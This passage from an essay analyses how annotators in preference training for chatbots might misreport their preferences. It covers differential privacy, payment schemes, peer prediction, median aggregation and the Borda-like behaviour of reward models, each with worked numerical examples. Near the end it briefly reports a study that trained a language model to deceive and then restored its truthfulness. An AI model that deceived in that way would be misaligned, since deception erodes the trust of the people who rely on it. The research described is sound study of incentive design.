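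With 500 annotators of each type, *a* leads by 125 points, and the mechanism still picks it with probability 0.998. An annotator in this group gains about 0.00001 from a single lie, but would have gained nothing under the adding-up rule. With the noise, an annotator can gain a very small amount by lying in every situation, instead of a large amount in a few.

### What the privacy argument doesn't need

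The privacy cap doesn't depend on what an annotator knows about the others or on how their reports arise, unlike the guarantee of strategyproofness in the large. An annotator who has read the other 1,000 reports, and knows that exactly 666 of them come from brevity annotators, gains only 0.0016 from her lie. The cap also holds if the others are lying or if they were hired by quota.

The developer doesn't need to know what annotators want, because McSherry and Talwar's result holds for any bounded utility function. Nissim and Xiao point out that this can be a person's expected future utility, given today's outcome. For example, an annotator might hope that the chatbot will send customers to her brother's shop next year. Her expected benefit depends on which model the developer ends up with, so the cap applies to it.

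The argument does not rely on payments. McSherry and Talwar add that the guarantee extends to coalitions and repeated use, but weakens as the coalition or the number of uses grows.

Their own examples were auctions, where exact truthfulness can be expensive for the seller. Wu (2021), in *Differential Privacy and Mechanism Design*, imagines an app with four possible buyers, who value it at $1, $1, $2.01 and $4. The single price that brings in the most money is $2.01, because two people buy and pay $4.02 in total. If the $4 buyer claims she would pay only $1, the best price according to the reports falls to $1, and she saves $1.01.

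The seller can instead draw the price from the exponential mechanism, using revenue as the score. This leaves buyers a small incentive to lie. Roth shows that with n buyers whose values run from 0 to 1, it brings in the best possible revenue minus an amount of order log(n)/ε. The best exactly truthful auction he knew of loses an amount of order √n. For a million buyers and ε = 0.1, the losses are roughly 140 and 1,000, respectively, ignoring constant factors.

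### Exact truthfulness with payments

*The Exponential Mechanism for Social Welfare* (Huang and Kannan, 2012) shows that adding payments to the exponential mechanism removes the remaining incentive to lie. This applies when the score is the participants' total reported value and Δ is 1, as in the annotator example.

Their proof borrows a fact from physics. Particles of a gas settle into their possible energy states with probabilities that follow the same exponential formula, and those probabilities minimise a quantity called free energy. In the same way, the exponential mechanism picks the set of probabilities that maximises

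expected total value + (2/ε) × entropy,

where entropy measures how evenly the mechanism spreads its choice over the options. So although the mechanism looks like a noisy attempt to maximise total value, it maximises this other quantity exactly.

This lets Huang and Kannan apply the idea behind the Vickrey–Clarke–Groves (VCG) scheme, a standard payment rule under which each participant pays for the loss that her report causes to the others. They calculate how high the quantity above could be if it counted only the other participants' values, and charge each person the amount by which her report reduces it. Her value minus her payment then equals the full quantity, calculated with her true values, minus a sum that she can't affect. The mechanism maximises the full quantity if she reports her true values, so no lie can leave her better off. As ε goes to infinity, the noise disappears and the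 scheme becomes VCG.

In the near-tie at ε = 0.1, their formula charges a brevity annotator about 0.0004 if she is honest and about 0.0035 if she lies. The lie gains her 0.0016 through its effect on the model but raises her charge by 0.0031, so she loses 0.0016 overall.

This exactness requires a more complex procedure and stronger assumptions. Annotators must be able to put a money value on a model's behaviour, and the developer must collect a different amount from each of them. The payments can leak information about the reports, so Huang and Kannan suggest adding noise to the payments too. They also have no efficient general way to compute the choice and the payments. This isn't a problem when there are only two behaviours to choose from, but it probably would be with all the models that a training run could produce. Their method also works only for a developer who wants to maximise total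 value, whereas McSherry and Talwar's cap applies to any private procedure, whatever it is designed to achieve.

When ε is 0.1, this effort prevents a gain of 0.0016. Payments are more useful when ε is large, because they keep honesty optimal at any ε. A developer who uses them can choose ε for accuracy and privacy alone, without having to make it small enough to keep lies unprofitable.

### Choosing ε

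Nissim and colleagues object that McSherry and Talwar leave it unclear how to set ε. A lower value weakens the incentive to lie but makes the choice less accurate, and the original paper has no framework for weighing one against the other. The two-behaviour example shows how sharp the conflict can be with about 1,000 annotators:

| ε | Chance of a with 500 of each type | Lead needed to win 99% of the time | Gain from the lie in the near-tie |
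|---|---|---|---|
| 0.001 | 0.516 | 9,190 points | 0.00002 |
| 0.01 | 0.651 | 919 points | 0.0002 |
| 0.1 | 0.998 | 92 points | 0.0016 |
| 1 | more than 0.999 | 9.2 points | 0.016 |
| 8 | more than 0.999 | 1.1 points | 0.12 |

At ε = 0.01, the mechanism picks b about a third of the time, even though a wins the honest count by 500 to 375. At ε = 8, it follows the totals closely, but the annotator gains nearly half as much from the lie as under the adding-up rule. A value around 0.1 works well for this group because a leads by 125 points. If a led by only 20 points, the mechanism would pick it just 73% of the time at the same ε.

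The developer has to set ε in advance, based on a guess about how large the important leads will be. If she chose ε after seeing the totals, an annotator's report could influence the choice, and the guarantee for a fixed ε wouldn't cover that influence.

Any private rule faces this conflict, not just the exponential mechanism. Suppose a private rule chooses between a and b, and picks b with probability 1% for one list of reports and 99% for another. If we turn the first list into the second by changing one report at a time, each change can multiply the probability of b by at most e^ε, so at ε = 0.1 it takes at least 39 changes to raise it from 1% to 50%. By the same reasoning, it takes at least another 39 to reduce the probability of a from 50% to 1%. No private rule can therefore respond decisively to a difference of a few reports. Birrell and Pass prove separate lower bounds for approximately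 strategyproof voting rules, whether or not those rules are private.

Adding annotators eases the conflict, because a's lead grows with the group if the mix of types stays the same. The exponential mechanism's accuracy then depends on ε multiplied by the number of annotators, so with ten times as many people, an ε one tenth as large gives the same accuracy.

Pai and Roth suggest ε = 1/log n as an example for the auction, where n is the number of buyers. The incentive to lie then disappears as n grows, while the seller still gets nearly all of the best possible revenue, provided that this revenue grows faster than (log n)². But 1/log n shrinks very slowly. With a million participants it is about 0.07, which gives g = 0.036. Roth's example of ε = 1/√n shrinks faster. With a million annotators, half of each type, it gives ε = 0.001 and g = 0.0005, and a's lead of 125,000 points still makes it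 practically certain to win. With 1,000 annotators, ε is 0.03 and a wins 88% of the time.

These formulas describe what is possible as a group grows, but a developer with a fixed number of annotators can't tell from them how much accuracy to give up for a smaller g. That depends on how likely annotators are to lie for a small gain and how much damage their lies would do. Nissim and colleagues choose a balance for their own mechanism, whose average score falls short of the best by an amount of order √(ln n / n). The mechanism combines the exponential mechanism with a small chance of using a second rule that leaves an annotator who lies worse off, since a small ε alone gives annotators little reason to prefer the truth.

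## If no lie pays, why would anyone tell the truth?

Differential privacy limits what an annotator can gain by telling the truth as well as by lying. Nissim and colleagues therefore object that privacy alone gives her hardly any reason to report honestly rather than at random.

A caution annotator values a at 1/2 and b at 0. In the group of 500 brevity annotators and 500 caution annotators, with the exponential mechanism at ε = 0.1, clicking at random instead of answering honestly takes about half a point off a's total, which lowers her expected utility by 0.00002. If she would pay $1,000 to move from the worst possible outcome to the best, her honest report is worth about 2 cents to her. In the near-tie of 667 and 334, it would be worth about $3.

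A large population alone leads to the same problem, because under the adding-up rule a person in this group gains exactly nothing from reporting honestly.

### When the lie is always slightly better

Nissim and colleagues also give an example in which a private rule makes lying the best choice for everyone. A seller has unlimited copies of a digital product and can charge $0.50 or $1. Each buyer values the product at $0.60 or $1.10, and the seller asks each buyer which. The seller then draws the price from the exponential mechanism, using revenue as the score.

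All buyers would rather pay 50 cents than $1. Reporting the lower value reduces the revenue the seller expects at $1 but doesn't change the revenue expected at 50 cents, because everyone buys at that price. This makes the lower price more likely, whatever the others report. So reporting the lower value is a dominant strategy, even for buyers who value the product at $1.10.

Suppose there are 1,000 buyers who each value the product at $1.10, and ε = 0.1. If they are all honest, the seller almost certainly charges $1 and earns $1,000. If only one buyer lies, she gains less than a trillionth of a dollar. But if they all lie, the seller almost certainly charges 50 cents and earns $500, half of the best possible revenue. Each buyer is then 50 cents better off than if everyone had been honest, even though no buyer can ever gain more than about 0.6 cents from her own lie.

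The same thing can happen with annotators. With 500 of each type, a brevity annotator who reports the weights (1, −1) gains about 0.00001, and could never gain more than 0.0016 from this lie, whatever the others report. But if all 500 brevity annotators tell the same lie, a's reported total drops from 500 to 250, against 375 for b, and the chance that b is chosen rises from 0.2% to 99.8%. The true total falls by 125 points.

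The caution annotators can't cancel these lies by lying themselves, because the developer counts negative values as 0, so an honest caution annotator already helps a against b as much as she can.

The brevity annotators don't need to coordinate or even know how close the result is, because with the noise, the lie always helps them a little. They only need to know that the choice is between a and b, since the same lie could hurt them if the choice were between other behaviours.

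### Motives that have nothing to do with the model

When a report hardly affects the model, other considerations, most obviously effort, can easily matter more to the annotator. Suppose judging caution means checking an answer's claims, and a caution annotator thinks this is too much work for 2 cents. If she clicks at random instead, she loses almost nothing. But if all 500 caution annotators do this, a's expected total again falls to 250, and b almost certainly wins. Each annotator then loses nearly $500 on the scale above, although none of them could have prevented it alone.

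A developer who pays for each comparison adds to the problem by rewarding speed. Volunteers have no pay to lose, but they have little reason to be careful either. *Users as Annotators*, which proposes a filter for careless feedback from chatbot users, models a user's chance of picking the first of two responses as

1/2 + η(p − 1/2),

where p is the chance that a careful user would pick it and η is the user's attentiveness, from 0 for a coin toss to 1 for full care. The data alone can't separate attentiveness from strength of preference. An attentive crowd that prefers one model's responses 60% of the time produces the same labels as a crowd with η = 0.2 whose careful members would always prefer them. The proposed filter therefore needs an outside estimate of how often careful people prefer each model, which the developer could get from a few dozen expert labels.

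Random clicking weakens the majority's signal but doesn't reverse it. If 60% of careful annotators prefer response x to response y and half of all annotators toss a coin, x still gets 55% of the choices. A motive that pushes people in the same direction is more dangerous. If some annotators always choose y because it is shorter and quicker to approve, x loses its majority once they make up more than a sixth of the group.

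Some annotators might choose an answer because they enjoy expressing a view, for example by favouring responses that praise their party. Their reports can be honest if the view is sincere, but they can also exaggerate it. Others might hide an unpopular preference in case a colleague sees it. Some dislike lying, and a very low gain from lying helps keep them honest because they give up almost nothing by telling the truth.

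### Would a mild taste for honesty be enough?

Leung and Lui (2012), in *Bayesian Mechanism Design with Efficiency, Privacy, and Approximate Truthfulness*, argue that in many settings people will be honest when the gain from lying is small. Telling the truth is simple, while working out a beneficial lie can take effort, and lying can be psychologically uncomfortable. Much of the research on approximate truthfulness relies on a similar assumption.

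In the group with 500 of each type, a brevity annotator with $1,000 at stake gains about 1 cent by lying. Even in the near-tie, she gains only about $1.60. A mild dislike of lying would outweigh either amount, and so might the few minutes needed to work out the lie.

This is a good reply to the worry about annotators who want to steer the model, but a weaker one to the worry about lazy annotators. Telling the truth is simple only for an annotator who already knows which answer she prefers. If she has to compare two long answers, she must read them first, and clicking at random is simpler. Reducing g doesn't reduce the reading time, so her taste for honesty must also be strong enough to outweigh the effort of reading.

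There is also evidence that people misreport when they have nothing to gain. The procedure that assigns American medical graduates to hospital residencies gives applicants essentially no way to benefit from ranking hospitals untruthfully. Rees-Jones and Skowronek (2018), in *An Experimental Investigation of Preference Misrepresentation in the Residency Match*, gave a similar matching task, with money at stake, to 1,714 medical students who had just been through the procedure, and 23% misrepresented their preferences. These students were educated and had recently used such a system, so the result suggests that many people don't recognise when honesty is their best choice.

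Evidence from large elections is more reassuring. Using data from a Japanese general election, Kawai and Watanabe (2013), in *Inferring Strategic Voting*, estimated that 63% to 85% of voters took into account the chance that their vote would matter, but that only 1.4% to 4.2% of these strategic voters chose a candidate other than their favourite. However, a strategic voter whose favourite is already one of the two leading candidates has no reason to switch, so the low figure doesn't show that those who stuck with their favourite valued honesty.

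Neither study involved annotators, but the higher figure is useful for a rough test. Suppose 23% of the 500 brevity annotators report (1, −1). Then a's lead falls from 125 points to 67.5, and at ε = 0.1 it still wins 97% of the time. With 600 brevity annotators and 400 caution annotators, a leads by only 50 points when everyone is honest. If 23% of the brevity annotators lie, b leads by 19 points and wins 72% of the time. So a developer can tolerate a fair number of liars when the honest lead is large, but not when it is small.

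### Holding people to what they reported

Nissim and colleagues penalize lies by using, with probability q, a "commitment mechanism" instead of the exponential mechanism. The commitment mechanism picks an option at random, ignoring everyone's reports, and then makes each person act as if her report were true.

In one of their examples, a government can afford two of three retraining programmes, and each person will attend her favourite of the two. People value their first, second and third choices at 3, 2 and 1. Someone might falsely rank her second choice last to make the government more likely to fund her first. Under the commitment mechanism, the government draws a pair of programmes at random and assigns each person to the one she ranked higher. If it draws her second and third choices, her lie puts her in the third, which she values at 1 instead of 2.

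Honesty is the best strategy if

q · p · γ ≥ 2ε.

γ is the smallest loss that any lie would cause if the mechanism drew the option that best exposes it, and p is the smallest chance of drawing such an option. The left side is the expected penalty for a lie, and the right side is the cap on what the lie could gain through the exponential mechanism. In the retraining example, p is 1/3. If we divide the utilities by 3 so that none is above 1, then γ is also 1/3, so q must be at least 18ε.

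The price of this honesty is that the government sometimes ignores what people want. Nissim and colleagues choose ε and q to balance that loss against the noise in the exponential mechanism, which gives their error of order √(ln n / n) for n people. In the retraining example, their formulas give these values:

| People | ε | Chance q of ignoring the reports | Limit on the loss in average utility |
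|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 0.024 | 43% | none below 1 |
| 100,000 | 0.0033 | 6% | 0.18 |
| 1,000,000 | 0.0012 | 2% | 0.06 |

With 1,000 people, the formula guarantees nothing, because nobody's utility can exceed 1 anyway.

Random dictatorship could also penalize lying, but each of n people would have only a 1 in n chance of being the dictator, so the penalty would shrink as the group grew. The commitment mechanism applies to everyone at once, so its penalty doesn't depend on the number of people.

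Holding people to their reports isn't enough if one report can still change the result. Nissim and colleagues show this with a seller who charges $1 if any buyer reports a high value, and otherwise charges almost nothing. If everyone else reports a low value, a buyer who values the product at $1.10 would raise her own price by nearly $1 if she told the truth. A rare penalty for lying won't outweigh that, so everyone can keep lying.

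This solution is hard to apply to annotators because they all share one model. Nissim and colleagues need each person to make her own choice after the result. The mechanism must be able to restrict that choice, and people with different preferences must choose differently in at least one case. In the retraining example, people choose which programme to attend. An annotator makes no such choice when the developer releases the same chatbot to everyone.

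The developer could create a penalty for lying by giving each annotator a personal chatbot. With probability q, the developer would pick at random either the pair a and b or the pair with features (1, 1) and (1/2, 0), and give each annotator whichever behaviour in that pair suits her reported weights. A brevity annotator who reported (1, −1) loses nothing with the first pair, because she still gets b, her true favourite. With the second pair, she gets (1/2, 0) instead of (1, 1) and loses 1/2. Her expected penalty is therefore q/4, so at ε = 0.1 the general condition requires q to be at least 0.8. For this lie, which never gains her more than 0.0016, a q of about 0.6% would be enough.

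Even so, the penalty works only if she uses that chatbot and can't switch to another. Many paid annotators may never use the model they help to train. The method also needs the number of options to be small compared with the number of people, or at least a few options that expose every lie, but a training run can produce an enormous number of different models.

Leung and Lui suggest checking the reports of a few people instead. They say this is realistic for facts such as income, age or address. But a developer has no record that would show whether someone really prefers brevity.

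### People who want to hide their preferences

A wish for privacy gives people a reason to lie even when the rule is differentially private. *Truthful Mechanisms for Agents that Value Privacy* (Chen, Chong and colleagues, 2012) describes rules constructed by Xiao that are both exactly truthful and differentially private. Xiao pointed out that this combination may not be enough. Under an exactly truthful rule, honesty may have no advantage over lying, and differential privacy reduces the risk of exposure without removing it, so even a small concern about privacy can lead someone to lie.

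Chen and colleagues solve this problem for a vote between two candidates. The organiser draws a random whole number r, where each value k has a probability proportional to e^(−ε|k|), and declares the first candidate the winner if her lead in votes is at least r. They assume that a voter loses little privacy if the outcome would have been about equally likely whatever she reported, because it then reveals little about her.

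To see why this makes people honest, we can hold r and everyone else's votes fixed. If a voter's report doesn't change the winner, the outcome reveals the same amount about her either way, so she gains nothing by lying. If it does change the winner, honesty gets her the candidate she prefers. If that is worth $10 to her, and the effect of any outcome on her privacy is worth between a $4 loss and a $4 gain, lying could improve her privacy by at most $8, so she does better to be honest. As long as the voter cares who wins, the organiser can always make ε small enough that the most she could gain in privacy is worth less to her than getting the candidate she prefers.

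The argument holds however small her chance of changing the winner is. In an election where two thirds of voters favour one candidate, that chance shrinks exponentially as the electorate grows, but her expected loss from reduced privacy if she votes honestly shrinks with it. The noise also does little harm to the result. On average, it disappoints fewer than 1/ε people who would have been satisfied under an exact majority vote. At ε = 0.1 that is fewer than 10 people, whether there are a thousand voters or a million.

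The privacy argument doesn't extend to effort. A voter's loss of privacy matters only in the rare cases where her report changes the winner, but an annotator spends the same ten minutes reading two answers whether or not her report changes the result. The privacy argument also depends on the organiser announcing only the winner. If the developer published each person's labels or the exact count, an annotator's report could expose her without changing the result.

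### Paying for informative answers

Payments can compensate annotators for their effort, but a developer who can't check an annotator's preference has to base the payment on other people's reports. Peer prediction is a family of payment rules that do this by rewarding reports that help predict what others say.

Cummings, Ioannidis and Ligett (2015), in *Truthful Linear Regression*, apply the idea to a statistical model that predicts a person's answer from her characteristics. They assume that the analyst can verify the characteristics but not the answer. In the version for people with no privacy concerns, the payment is

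A − B(s − 2st + t²).

A and B are fixed amounts, and s is the prediction of her answer from everyone else's data. t is the prediction the analyst would make from her own report and characteristics, using prior knowledge about the population. For any given s, she earns most when t equals s. She doesn't know s, but if the others are honest, answering truthfully makes t the best estimate of it. For example, if s is 0.6, a lie that moves t from 0.6 to 0.4 costs her 0.04B.

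If the whole output of a procedure is differentially private, including what each person earns, an annotator's payment must be nearly the same whatever she reports, so it can't reward honesty. Cummings and colleagues therefore use joint differential privacy, which limits how much her report can affect the published model and other people's payments but lets it affect her own.

Cummings and colleagues claim that, under some technical assumptions, most people have no reason to lie, and that as the group grows, the model becomes accurate and the total payment shrinks towards zero. The total shrinks this way because people need compensation only for their loss of privacy, which falls as ε falls. They acknowledge that it would not shrink to zero if each person also needed a fixed amount of compensation, as annotators do for the time they spend reading. *Truthful High Dimensional Sparse Linear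 Regression* (2024) extends the approach to models with many characteristics, only a few of which matter. Honesty is approximately optimal there for nearly everyone, with a possible gain from lying that shrinks faster than 1/n.

A developer could use a simpler rule and pay annotators for agreeing with the majority. *A Tunable Incentive Mechanism for Binary Aggregation Without Verification* (Chen and Golab, 2026) analyzes a rule under which everyone on the majority side shares a reward and everyone on the minority side shares a penalty. In the model, a yes-or-no question has a correct answer that nobody can verify. Each person either examines the question and reports what she finds, or ignores it and gives the answer that seemed more likely from the start. Chen and Golab ask which ratios of reward to penalty make examining the question worthwhile.

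The answer depends on how many people are already careful and how often careful people are right. The standard setting works with 5 people if 2 ignore the question and the others are wrong 15% of the time, but no ratio works with 11 people if 5 ignore the question and the others are wrong 45% of the time. A larger reward doesn't always help, because people who ignore the question sometimes gain more from it than people who examine the question. The analysis also leaves out any benefit from influencing the result, which is what an annotator with an agenda wants to do.

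Paying for agreement is especially risky when annotators have different preferences and no answer is correct. Suppose 30% of annotators prefer response b, and one of them thinks there is a 40% chance that a randomly chosen colleague does too. If she earns a bonus for matching that colleague, she has a 40% chance of getting it by choosing b and a 60% chance by choosing a. With a private rule, her influence on the model is too small to outweigh even a modest bonus, so she and others like her choose a, and the minority's preference disappears from the data.

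A better rule would reward her for being informative rather than for matching. Qiu, Carroll and Allen (2026), in *Truthfulness Despite Weak Supervision*, score one participant's answer by how much it helps an expert to predict another participant's answer:

log(probability of the other answer, given hers) − log(probability of the other answer).

In this example, honestly choosing b raises the expert's estimate of the chance that the colleague prefers b from 30% to 40%. Choosing a would lower it to about 26%. Since she thinks the true chance is 40%, she expects a score of about +0.02 for b and −0.03 for a, so honesty gives her the higher expected score even though she is in the minority. The developer would have to make this difference worth more than g plus any extra effort an honest answer takes. A smaller g therefore makes it cheaper to reward honesty.

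Qiu and colleagues show that if all participants and experts start from the same beliefs about how answers are distributed, everyone being honest is an equilibrium, and no other equilibrium gives anyone a higher expected score. If their beliefs differ, honesty is still approximately optimal as long as there are enough participants and experts and the differences aren't too extreme. In their experiments, the participants were language models with up to 405 billion parameters. Training on these scores restored most of the truthfulness that an 8-billion-parameter model had lost when they trained it to deceive. They didn't test the scores on human annotators, who might be tired, distrust the payment formula or care about the trained model.

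## Does ordinary preference training leave each annotator with little influence?

Without privacy noise, an annotator's influence depends on how the developer combines the reports. Kleine Buening and colleagues prove that two methods other researchers proposed in 2024 for training on conflicting preferences are not strategyproof. One, Pessimistic Social Welfare, looks for the model with the highest total value to the annotators. With unlimited data it becomes the adding-up rule, so the lie in the two-annotator example also works on it.

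The other method, MaxMin-RLHF, trains the model to maximize the utility of the worst-off annotator. Suppose the first annotator again has weights (1, 0) for brevity and caution, but the second values both equally, with weights (1/2, 1/2).

| | a | b |
|---|---|---|
| First annotator, honest report | 1/2 | 3/4 |
| Second annotator, honest report | 1/2 | 3/8 |
| Lower value if both are honest | 1/2 | 3/8 |
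| First annotator, reporting (1, −1) | 0 | 3/4 |
| Lower value after her false report | 0 | 3/8 |

Honest reports lead to a. The false report leads to b, and the first annotator gains 1/4.

More annotators don't help here. If a thousand people with the second annotator's preferences join, the lowest values in the table stay the same, and one lie still gains 1/4, because a minimum can depend on a single report. The liar doesn't need a near-tie, as she did in a large group under the adding-up rule, where the sum dilutes each report.

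### One annotator against a thousand

Kleine Buening and colleagues also prove that a single liar can make the model chosen by Pessimistic Social Welfare almost arbitrarily bad. The liar overstates how much she values a feature that nobody, including her, cares about.

Here is their construction with example numbers. Each behaviour has three features: brevity, caution and the use of bullet points. Behaviour a has the values (0.9999, 0, 0) and b has (0, 0.01, 0.99995). A thousand annotators each give brevity a weight of 0.001. One annotator cares only about caution and gives it a weight of 1. Nobody cares about bullet points.

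| | a | b |
|---|---|---|
| The thousand brevity annotators together | 0.9999 | 0 |
| Caution annotator, honest report (0, 1, 0) | 0 | 0.01 |
| Total if everyone is honest | 0.9999 | 0.01 |
| Caution annotator, reporting (0, 0, 1) | 0 | 0.99995 |
| Total after her false report | 0.9999 | 0.99995 |

The lie makes b win narrowly. The liar gains only 0.01, but the true total falls from 0.9999 to 0.01, a loss of 99%.

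This apparent failure of the large-population argument depends heavily on how little the other annotators care. Each may report weights with a length of up to 1, but theirs have a length of only 0.001. They would choose a over b in 50.025% of comparisons. It would take millions of comparisons to distinguish this from a coin toss, but the proof assumes unlimited data. If each of them had put a weight of 0.01 on brevity, the total for a would have been about 10, and no permitted report could have overturned it. The loss is nearly all the benefit available to the annotators, but it averages only about 0.001 per person across all 1,001 of them.

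The liar also has to pick a feature that the other annotators ignore. If each of the thousand disliked bullet points with a weight of just −0.001, they would cancel the liar's report. The lie works only if the rule counts how strongly people claim to feel. If the developer rescaled every report to the same length, the thousand annotators who prefer brevity would outweigh the liar a thousand to one, but rescaling would also erase real differences in how much people care.

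### What exact strategyproofness costs

Kleine Buening and colleagues prove that any method nobody can ever manipulate must in some cases lose at least (k − 1)/k of the best possible total, where k is the number of annotators. This bound gets worse as the group grows, from half with two annotators to 99.9% with a thousand.

The proof constructs a training problem that works like an election. Each response has its own feature, so annotators can rank the responses in any order. Each annotator values her favourite at 1, her second choice at just under 1, and everything else at almost 0. By the Gibbard–Satterthwaite theorem, a strategyproof method that uses no randomness must either always follow the same annotator, called a dictator, or have only two possible responses to choose from.

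If the method follows a dictator, it picks her favourite response even if that response is worth almost nothing to the other 999 annotators and her second choice is the favourite of all of them. It then picks a response worth about 1 in total over one worth nearly 1,000. If the method can instead pick from only two responses, everyone may dislike both.

Adding randomness doesn't fix the method. If each of the thousand annotators has a different favourite but they all share the same second choice, random dictatorship always picks somebody's favourite, worth about 1 in total, and never the shared second choice, worth nearly 1,000. A random rule can also mix in votes between fixed pairs of responses, but with enough possible responses, those pairs will rarely include the shared second choice.

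These cases all involve an excellent compromise that the method can't reach. Wojtowicz and colleagues looked for this problem in real preferences about kidney allocation, food donation, trolley problems and chatbot responses (from 2,387 annotators). They also prove that random dictatorship's worst-case loss is unbounded, but in all four datasets it lost only a limited fraction of the best possible welfare. The theorem rules out a guarantee, but it doesn't show how well a strategyproof method would do with a typical group of annotators.

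### Medians instead of totals

Kleine Buening and colleagues propose a method that is only approximately strategyproof, and base it on medians. They call it Pessimistic Median of MLEs. An MLE, or maximum likelihood estimate, is the set of weights that makes an annotator's observed choices most probable. The method has five steps:

1. The developer fits a separate set of weights to each annotator's own comparisons.
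2. Around each fit, she draws a range that very probably contains the weights the annotator is using. The range narrows as the annotator makes more comparisons.
3. She picks one set of weights from each annotator's range and takes the median for each feature separately. Repeating this for every possible combination of picks gives her a collection of medians.
4. She scores each candidate model by the lowest value that any of these medians gives it. This is the pessimistic part.
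5. She chooses the model with the highest score.

In the near-tie of 667 brevity annotators and 334 caution annotators, with unlimited data, the median weight is 1 for brevity and 0 for caution, so the method picks b. A brevity annotator who reports (1, −1) changes one of the 667 zeros for caution to −1, but the median stays at 0, as it would if they reported −1,000 for caution.

The method resists exaggeration because it ignores how strongly people feel, but for the same reason it can choose the option with the lower honest total. With 501 brevity annotators and 500 caution annotators, the medians are still 1 and 0, so b wins again, although the honest totals are 500.5 for a and 375.75 for b.

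The proof also assumes that the available models let the developer set each feature independently of the others. She then sets every feature with a positive median to its maximum and every feature with a negative median to its minimum. Only the sign of a median matters, so an annotator who likes a feature can do no better than to report a positive weight for it.

If the choice is only between a and b, the features can't be chosen separately, and an annotator can again gain by exaggerating. Suppose three annotators have the weights (0.5, 0), (0, 0.4) and (1, 0.4). The medians are 0.5 and 0.4, so a wins with a score of 0.45 to b's 0.375. If the first annotator reports (1, 0), the median for brevity rises to 1, and b wins by 0.75 to 0.7. By her true weights, she gains 0.125. Real chatbot responses probably have linked features too, since adding caveats makes a response longer.

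### Where the remaining gain comes from

Under these assumptions, the median method would be exactly strategyproof if the developer knew everyone's chosen weights. But she has to estimate those weights from a finite number of noisy choices, and an estimate can have the wrong sign.

An annotator who gives brevity a weight of only 0.05 picks the briefer answer 51% of the time when two answers differ by one unit of brevity. After 100 such comparisons, there is a 36% chance that she has picked it less than half the time, which would make her look like someone who prefers long answers. After 10,000 comparisons, the chance is 0.6%. She can protect herself by exaggerating her mild preference and picking the briefer answer more consistently than she otherwise would.

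Kleine Buening and colleagues prove that, with high probability, her gain from any misreport is at most about

κ · √(d/n),

leaving out a constant and a logarithm. Here d is the number of features and n is the number of comparisons that each annotator makes. κ (kappa) measures how poorly an annotator's questions cover the behaviours that training could lead to. If she never compares two answers that differ in caution, her weight for caution remains a guess and κ is large. She can't change κ by how she answers, but the developer can reduce it by choosing better questions. The questions have to cover every model that could result, because a lie might steer training towards an unusual one.

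Most of the remaining lies are fairly harmless. Under this method, an annotator has no reason to reverse the sign of a weight, and exaggerating a weight in its true direction doesn't weaken the guarantee on total welfare.

The bound on g depends on the number of annotators, k, only through the logarithm that the formula above leaves out, and it gets slightly worse as k grows. So collecting more comparisons from each person lowers the guaranteed limit on what a liar can gain, but hiring more people doesn't.

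More annotators are supposed to help with total welfare instead. The paper's bound on the welfare loss has two parts, again without constants and logarithms. The first, √(d/k), covers the difference between the median annotator and the average one. The second, k · √(d/n) multiplied by a measure of coverage, covers errors in estimating the weights. Suppose a developer can afford a million comparisons, there are ten features, and both coverage measures are 1:

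| Annotators (k) | Comparisons each (n) | Limit on gain from lying | First part of welfare loss | Second part of welfare loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 10,000 | 0.03 | 0.32 | 3.2 |
| 1,000 | 1,000 | 0.10 | 0.10 | 100 |
| 10,000 | 100 | 0.32 | 0.03 | 3,162 |

With a fixed budget, ten times as many annotators make the limit on gain about three times looser. The second part of the bound on welfare loss soon exceeds the largest possible loss, so it guarantees nothing. It shrinks only if n grows faster than k². The factor of k may come from the proof more than from the method, because if every annotator's estimated weight for a feature is within 0.1 of the true value, the median is too.

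The first part has a more basic problem. The proof assumes that the median and the average converge as the group grows, which is true if opinions are spread symmetrically but not in general. Suppose 60% of annotators mildly like bullet points, with a weight of 0.1, and 40% strongly dislike them, with a weight of −1. The median is 0.1, so the model uses as many bullet points as it can. The average is −0.34, so the annotators would be better off in total with as few as possible. Adding more annotators in the same proportions doesn't change either number.

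The result is awkward for the large-population argument because the method's g is provably small for reasons other than the size of the group. The median stops exaggeration, and plenty of data on each person keeps estimation errors from making it profitable. But the bound holds whatever the others report, so it doesn't rule out that a liar's average gain falls as the group grows.

### Why one reward model acts like a Borda count

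Most developers fit one reward model to everyone's comparisons. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2026), a statistical overview, points out that the standard preference model assumes all annotators share one preference mechanism. When they don't, the fitted reward model acts like the Borda count. Both Kleine Buening et al. and An and Du cite *Distributional Preference Learning* (2023), by Siththaranjan, Laidlaw and Hadfield-Menell, for this result.

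Suppose that every response has its own score and that every pair of responses appears equally often. Bradley–Terry fitting adjusts the scores until each response's predicted wins equal its actual wins. A response with a higher score has a better predicted chance against every rival, so it has more predicted wins and therefore more actual wins. Ranking responses by score is then the same as ranking them by their share of wins, which is the Borda count.

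An annotator can exploit this by claiming that a strong rival to their favourite loses to weak responses. Imagine 1,001 annotators who each compare every pair among 100 responses and always pick the one they prefer. Of these annotators, 549 rank x first and y second, while 452 rank y first and x second. Everyone agrees that the other 98 responses are worse. Then x leads y by 97 wins. If one supporter of y now claims that all 98 weak responses are better than x, x loses 98 wins and y finishes one win ahead.

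So one annotator overturned a 55–45 majority by changing 98 of nearly five million labels. She lowered x's share of wins by only a tenth of a percentage point, but the majority's preference for x over y contributed even less to that share, because it affected only one comparison in 99.

To do this, an annotator must see x paired with many weak responses. This is easy if the developer uses a fixed set of responses, but in ordinary chatbot training an annotator often sees two fresh answers to a prompt and never sees either again. She would instead have to mark down a style of answer wherever it appears and hope that the reward model generalises as she wants.

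### When the model samples its answers

Wojtowicz and colleagues start from the same match between predicted and actual wins, but their conclusion is much more favorable to RLHF. They assume that annotators' utilities are linear in the features, that the deployed model faces the same mix of questions as the annotators did, and that it answers by sampling. If its reward model gives y a 60% chance of beating x, it chooses y over x 60% of the time, instead of always choosing the response with the higher score.

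The paper proves that, under these assumptions, the trained model gives everyone the same expected welfare as a procedure that, for each question, picks a random annotator from those who labelled it and does what she would have chosen. If one annotator contributes a thousandth of the labels on every question, the procedure follows her a thousandth of the time. Her report can change nothing else, whatever the other annotators say. Her gain from lying is therefore at most a thousandth of what she has at stake, as the third premise of the large-population argument requires.

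The supporter of y who buried x would now hurt herself. Whenever the procedure draws her for a question comparing x with a weak response, her lie makes it choose the weak response, although she prefers x. Her lies also lower the fitted score of x relative to y, which she likes, but the harm is greater over all the questions together.

Whether an annotator can gain by lying depends on what she can misstate. If honest annotators always pick the response they prefer, a liar can only misstate the direction of a preference, and each reversed answer works against her. RLHF then amounts to the strategyproof issue-by-issue vote from the first section, with each question settled by the share of annotators on each side.

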